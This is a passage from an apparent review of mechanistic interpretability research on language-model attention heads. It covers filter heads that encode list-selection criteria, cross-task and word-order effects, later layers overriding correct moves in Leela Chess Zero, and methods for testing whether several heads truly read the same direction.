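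The researchers repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 2 27B with prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Moving queries between any two of these languages worked 76 to 85 percent of the time, about as often as moving them within one language. Changing a list from a single line to bullet points made little difference either.

A query taken from a prompt about fruit might contain the answer, such as "plum", instead of the criterion. The edited head could still have picked out an apple over a watch, because an apple is more like a plum. To rule this out, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts whose lists contained no fruit, and the success rate was still 80 percent. They also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item after moving the queries, and the model chose the unrelated item in 78 percent of cases. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made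 the model pick the item that was a fruit or a vehicle, with a success rate of 65 percent.

These results are good evidence that the queries encode what to look for. They are weaker evidence that all 79 heads read the same direction, because the edit replaces each head's query with that head's own query from the other prompt. The heads could get "fruit" from one shared direction in the residual stream or from many separate ones. The researchers also copied the whole residual stream at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, and in the middle layers this transferred the criterion about 70 percent of the time. So the information is in the stream that the heads read, but it could still be encoded in many directions, because the copy included the whole activation.

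### Shared heads with different contents

Sen Sharma and colleagues used six tasks that first require finding matching items in a list but ask for different kinds of answer. They searched for filter heads separately on each task, then blocked those heads from bringing information from the list to the end of the prompt. The model had answered all the test questions correctly before they blocked the heads.

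| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy afterwards | After blocking random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The first four tasks depend heavily on these heads. Heads found on one of them usually worked on the other three, with success rates of at least 70 percent, except for heads found on multiple choice. Counting and checking for a match evidently use a mostly different mechanism, even though a person would describe all six tasks as starting with the same step.

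When the researchers moved a query from one task to another, transfers involving the first or last match worked poorly, even though the same heads were important in those tasks. The researchers suspect that these queries combine the criterion with information about the task, encoding "the last fruit" instead of "fruit". Comparing only the lists of heads would therefore have suggested that the four tasks share a code for fruit, when some of them may share only the components that process it.

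The same caution applies to *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, in which Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested heads that retrieve facts from long documents. They used eight tasks based on companies' annual reports and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within each model, removing the most important heads for one task also broadly affected the other tasks. This suggests that the tasks share a pool of heads, but removing a head can't show whether it carried the same information in each task.

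Only 7 of the 79 filter heads were among the top 79 heads that supply function vectors. The heads for function vectors and concept vectors barely overlapped either. Function-vector heads almost never moved the criterion to a new prompt, but removing them lowered accuracy to 88 percent, so they seem to help with some other part of the task.

### The same question asked first

The filter heads nearly stop working if the prompt asks for the fruit before giving the list. In Gemma 2 27B, moving queries between two such prompts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when the question came last. The model answers correctly almost every time in either order.

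Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that when the question comes before the items, a model can mark each item as a match or not while reading it, and then only has to find the mark at the end. They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B by replacing the activations at each item with activations for the same word in neutral text, which removes any mark but keeps the word's meaning. Accuracy fell to 46 percent when the question came first but stayed at 96 percent when it came last. They also gave the mark to an item that matched neither the original question nor the one they were patching in. When they patched the early and middle layers, the model chose the marked item.

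So a map of which heads read a concept may be accurate for one prompt and wrong for another that differs only in word order. In Llama, queries from question-first prompts still worked 40 percent of the time when the researchers moved them into question-last prompts, so the filter heads contained some of the criterion even while the model relied mainly on the marks. If an edit to these heads fails when the question comes first, we learn which route the model used, but very little about whether it represents "fruit".

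### Information that later layers override

A component can also use information correctly even when the final output doesn't reflect it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built around a transformer with one token per square. For each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers to see which move the network would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, the network preferred the winning move at some intermediate layer but a different move at the final layer.

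Earlier research had found a head that looks ahead by carrying information from the destination square of the player's next move to that of the current move. Sandmann and colleagues cut that single connection in puzzles where the network showed signs of looking ahead and preferred the winning move at the second-to-last layer, but then played a different one. The winning move lost first place in 30 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections, so the head was helping to find the right move. Later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. Steering one of those layers to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the winning move in 72 percent of the puzzles.

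Someone who edited the information about the next move and recorded only the network's final choice might see no change in many of these puzzles and conclude that nothing was reading that information. Measuring intermediate layers as well would prevent this mistake. Similarly, swapping the direction for France may not change an answer even if a head reads that direction.

### When several readers count as one

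Suppose a swap changes the activity of ten heads. It is tempting to treat them as ten confirmations that the edited direction matters, but heads in later layers also read what earlier heads have written. If an edit adds v to the residual stream and this changes head A's output by a, then a later head B receives h + v + a. Let M be one of the matrices that B uses to read the stream, and suppose it sends v to zero. Ignoring rescaling,

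M(h + v + a) = Mh + Ma

Head B's activity changes even though B can't read the edited direction, v. If all nine heads other than A are like B, only A reads v. If A responded to v through a dormant pathway, the effects in all ten heads would reflect that one error.

The filter heads seem to have this problem. When a transfer failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same list position as the earlier prompt's correct answer, so the queries carried a position as well as a criterion. Sen Sharma and colleagues think the later heads' queries may have included what earlier heads had already found. They removed the position by averaging the queries over versions of the prompt with the answer in different places, which raised the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points but doesn't make the heads independent of each other.

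A direct check is to hold head A's output at its unedited value and see whether B still responds. Measurements on the weights also avoid the problem, because they feed the direction into one component at a time. But they can't rule out that v is a bundle of separate codes, because heads that each read a different code would all respond to v, possibly with high gain. Measuring the gain for each code separately would reveal this, if the researcher can find the codes.

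Gain also measures how strongly a component responds to a direction, not what the direction represents in that component's computation. Components that read the same word's vector can have opposite effects on the output, as components in earlier and later layers did when the model had to avoid naming France. Components with different effects may still share a code, since a country can matter to several computations for different reasons. But a head might also respond to the France vector because that vector overlaps with the one for something else, such as the French language.

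To test for that, a researcher could record a head's output o on three runs: a prompt about France, the same prompt with the concept swapped for China, and a prompt that actually names China. The comparison is

agreement = cos(o_swap − o_France, o_China − o_France)

An agreement value near 1 would mean that the swap changes the head's output the same way naming China does. A head with high gain but an agreement near zero is responding to something in the vector other than the country. Holding the other heads at their unedited values during the swap would show how much of the agreement comes directly from the edited direction. The value would usually be lower, though, because those other heads also change on the real China prompt.
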